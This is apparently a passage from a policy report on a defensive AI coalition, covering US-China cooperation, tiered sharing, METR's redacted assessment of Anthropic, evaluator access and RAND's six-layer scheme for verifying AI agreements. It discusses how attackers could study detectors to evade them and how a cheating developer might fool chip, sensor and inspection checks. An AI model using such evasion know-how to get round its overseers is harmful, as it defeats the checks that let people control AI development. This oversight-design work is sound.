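The channel will be more credible if officials use it before a crisis. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings based on the existing U.S.-China talks about military safety at sea. They found that such dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a benefit. Meetings that depend on summits between the two presidents are not yet regular.

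### Should a defensive coalition include China?

The best reason to include China is that many of the models attackers and defenders use are Chinese, and a coalition could not otherwise influence them. The FBI says that attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose Chinese models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, also Chinese, to investigate a break-in at the company. Chinese developers can also make a release safer, as Moonshot did by leaving advanced attack skills out of the training data for Kimi 3.1. A common standard for testing open-weight models before release would achieve little if the companies that make the best ones had no part in it.

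The two governments also have some enemies in common. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising subject for early cooperation, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The governments can discuss a criminal group that attacks hospitals in both countries more easily than they can discuss their own hackers.

The case against sharing with rival states is strongest for working defences. A group with links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, and a government that sponsors such groups would have an obvious use for a better flaw-finding model. It could also study a shared detector to help its hackers evade detection. A defence that protects a hospital would also protect a military network, and neither side could easily check where the other had installed it. Bessent argues that America's best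 protection against dangerous Chinese models is to keep its technological lead.

China also has reasons to be cautious. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese state media and commentators had already said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). If the coalition offered China a ready-made monitoring program, Chinese engineers would be right to check it for backdoors.

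These objections apply to joint development and to sharing powerful tools. They are much weaker against sharing incident warnings or repairs, and China could take part in that sharing without joining the coalition's research.

### Widening circles

A defensive coalition could have both kinds of cooperation by organizing its members in widening circles, as in the Hoover plan. Bucknall and colleagues do not propose this scheme, but the coalition could use the risks they describe to decide how to divide its work among the circles.

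| Circle | What it could share |
|---|---|
| A few trusted governments and their laboratories | Weights of flaw-finding models, detectors, classified information about attacks |
| Other partners | Supervised use of those tools, training and most test results |
| All willing countries, including rivals | Incident warnings, safety standards, software repairs and open verification tools |

Scher and colleagues would build their coalition in the opposite order, with the United States and China forming its first executive council and other countries joining later. This makes sense for an agreement to stop dangerous research, because those two countries do most of it. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Defensive work is different because a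 better detector can protect its users even if China never joins.

China may not accept a place in the outermost circle, especially if the inner circles write the standards. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026 and could build a coalition around those. The two coalitions could still use the same definition of an incident and exchange warnings, as long as both had helped write the rules. Countries that belonged to both could carry messages between them, although each coalition might then share fewer secrets with those members.

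The circles would be hardest to maintain in an emergency. If a malicious program were spreading through Chinese hospitals and the coalition had a working detector, sharing it could help Chinese military hackers evade it later, but withholding it could let the program spread back to members. The coalition could offer to check suspicious files on its own computers, but China might refuse to send hospital data abroad. Sharing a list of digital fingerprints of known copies would be safer for both sides. But if the program rewrote itself, the list would miss the new versions, and the coalition would have to decide whether stopping the outbreak was worth giving away the detector. It could make that choice easier by preparing in advance a simpler detector that it would be willing to give away.

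## Who checks a coalition that keeps secrets?

A coalition that hides its misuse detector from attackers also hides the detector's mistakes from the people it should protect. If the detector wrongly blocks messages in one language, or a member government uses it to watch journalists, outsiders may never find out. A flaw-finding model is riskier still, because the same search that protects a hospital can also reveal how to break into a rival's power grid. Bengio's rules would forbid the laboratories from seeking military or economic dominance, but the ban does little good if only the laboratories can tell whether they are obeying it. Buterin distrusts central control for much the same reason. Transparency might help if outsiders could check what the coalition does without obtaining its technology.

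### What a secret programme can publish

A coalition can tell the public a good deal about itself without explaining how its defences work.

| What it publishes | Abuse this could reveal | What this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and forbidden uses | A member openly using a tool for a banned purpose | Hidden breaches, and uses that the wording does not clearly cover |
| Budget | A large programme of attack tools, or more computing power than the stated work needs | Misuse that costs little |
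| Membership | A company or government with a conflict of interest | Informal influence, and members that pass secrets to others |
| Decision rules | A government acting without a required vote | Pressure on members before they vote |
| Incident reports | Repeated failures, leaks and slow responses | Incidents that nobody noticed or that staff concealed |
| Test results | A defence that works worse than the coalition claims, or fails one group of users | Failures on cases that the testers left out |
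| A date for reviewing each secret | Old abuses, and secrecy that has outlived its purpose | Harm done before that date, and anything nobody wrote down |

Large projects show up in budgets, but small ones are easy to miss. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so an official could use a finished flaw-finding model to search a foreign ministry's systems without the expense standing out in the accounts. A public list of forbidden uses would not stop the official, but it would give staff who noticed the search a clear rule to point to and make it harder for a government to argue afterwards that the search had been allowed.

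The review date should depend on the secret. A coalition can usually publish a software flaw once most users have installed the repair. A retired detector may have to stay secret for longer, because its replacement probably makes some of the same mistakes. It would help if secrecy lapsed on the review date unless a named official gave reasons for an extension. The coalition could also publish a hash of each secret report on filing it, as Anthropic did with its unpublished findings, so that nobody could change the report unnoticed before its release.

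### Inspectors from inside the coalition

Member laboratories could inspect one another. They have the necessary skills and already know many of the secrets, so inspection would add little risk of a leak. A Canadian laboratory could, for example, run a French detector on messages that its makers had never seen. But laboratories that expect to be inspected in turn have a reason to be lenient, and they may overlook the same flaws. They are also unlikely to object to an abuse that all their governments want. The coalition could reduce leniency by choosing inspectors at random and paying them with money the inspected laboratory does not control.

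Staff often learn of a problem before inspectors do. For an American government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel for technical staff to dispute a decision and get a ruling. Someone else would present the case so that the employee stays anonymous. The project would also have an internal audit team and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Urgent warnings could follow the model of CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president, which cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

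Staff who raise concerns need legal protection. Former employees of AI companies told a House of Commons committee that contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from speaking up, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In a coalition that handles classified material, secrecy laws could discourage staff further unless those laws allowed them to take complaints to an outside body.

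### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Independent evaluators can also examine secrets and report to the public. The most useful example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. A secret coalition would need a similar arrangement, though METR's assessment was not about defence.

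Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. METR saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

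Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it had submitted a roughly 100-page report. Anthropic left the main conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the company down.

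#### What a reader can conclude

Some of the evidence was published. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one index, and METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Someone relying only on these numbers could reasonably believe that progress had sped up, but could not be confident that its pace had doubled.

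METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was consistent with that estimate but left readers with a different impression. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

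This is the best argument for confidential review, because nobody could have found the discrepancy from the public version alone. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with that report's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

#### What a reader cannot conclude

Readers cannot tell whether METR weighed the hidden evidence well. METR wrote that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in its final view. Readers have not seen that detail, so they cannot guess whether one more document would have changed the view again.

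The assessment also gives no reliable information about how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to check this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The equivalent in a coalition would be a check on whether the money and chips were going to defence, and the body being inspected should not be able to cancel it.

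Outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The two reasons deserve different weight because only the second protects the public, but readers cannot tell which one explains a given redaction. A coalition could add that disclosure would help attackers, which is often true and even harder to dispute.

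Readers therefore have to trust METR. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of the company's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The result may also have been welcome to Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, because some investors might like to hear that the company was speeding up.

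Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous investigator from a friendly one. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion came fairly close to this ideal, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as its authors. The Anthropic report, six weeks later, fell well short.

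#### Better terms for evaluators

Three weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic announced better terms for some evaluators under a separate programme. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives outsiders deep access and lets them report their reasoning. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, in the top tier, has similar publishing rights and nearly the same access as an employee, although model architecture is off limits. Anthropic can demand only narrowly defined redactions.

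Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an unusual condition in OpenAI's agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The condition protects the company from rumours, but it might also keep an employee's unsupported warning from reaching the public.

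Both companies choose their own evaluators. A coalition could do better by letting an outside body choose its evaluators and having someone other than the coalition settle disputes over redactions, much as IBBIS decides who may see the DNA-screening data. It could also show the complete report to a second group of evaluators and publish whether they agreed. That would give readers a reason to trust the verdict beyond one organisation's reputation, without revealing more secrets to the public.

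### Parliamentary committees

Elected representatives have a stronger claim to see secrets than evaluators do, especially if taxpayers fund the work. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic in November 2026 for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding material from the public but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

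Byrne's distinction is a good one. The committee had already complained that British law doesn't let the authorities demand access to models, and that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation. A government coalition could avoid such a standoff by writing the right of access into its founding treaty, before it had any secrets to protect. The member countries' parliaments could form a joint committee, since each parliament alone would see only its own country's part of the work.

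Politicians would need expert staff to make use of this access. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so a committee would be unlikely to settle the matter just by reading it. And if a committee approved an abuse in private, it would make the abuse look legitimate. Members should at least be able to tell the public that they object, even if they cannot reveal what they object to.

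### Checking AI development without seeing the model

All these checks rely on people telling the truth. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), examines how states could verify compliance with rules on AI even if a developer were determined to cheat. Inspectors would have to check whether the work a developer declares follows the rules, and whether the developer is hiding other work in a known data centre or a secret one. The paper describes six layers of verification. Each could in principle detect violations on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

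| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Untrustworthy suppliers and unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that all sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers still have to build or identify suitable devices |
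| Power meters and other sensors | Secure computers repeat parts of the declared work, and the sensors show whether the total adds up | A developer might design data or code to fool the test |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Everyone involved may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for hidden work | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

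The sensor method could let inspectors check a laboratory's claims without receiving a copy of the model's weights. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory declares a single training run that should draw about 60 megawatts. Secure computers that both sides trust repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and confirm that the results match, but the meters show a draw of 90 megawatts. The laboratory must then explain the other 30.

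Inspectors with working equipment could confirm how much computing power went into a model, or that it had passed a required test before wide release, but the equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices have yet to be built or properly tested against attack. A determined state could probably get around the chip and sensor layers for now. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. Inspection equipment could also leak secrets or concentrate power, especially if it could switch chips off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

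The paper's scope is a bigger limitation for a defensive coalition. Its checks cover work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, so they would catch the training of a large secret model but not the retraining of a small detector. They would also miss the official with the foreign ministry in mind, because a power meter gives much the same reading whether the person searching for flaws plans to report them or exploit them. Evaluators could check the coalition better by comparing its logs of what it searched with its reports to maintainers, and asking about every serious flaw it found but did not report.

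### Can transparency replace openness?

Transparency can provide most of the accountability people want from openness, and sometimes more. If a coalition published its detector's weights, outsiders could find the detector's errors but would not learn whom a government had used it against. Evaluators could learn that from the usage logs without the coalition publishing the detector.

Confidential review excludes people whom nobody thought to invite, such as the researcher who helped to break HAWK. A coalition could still get some help from such people by running a detector on its own computers and paying outsiders to look for the detector's errors, as companies already do with software flaws.

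Transparency does not give defenders outside the coalition the technology they need. Staff at a hospital in a non-member country could read the coalition's accurate budget, a full list of incidents and a favourable report from METR, and still have no way to detect a malicious program spreading through the hospital's computers. An audit can at most record whether the coalition offered the hospital a hosted detector or a repair.
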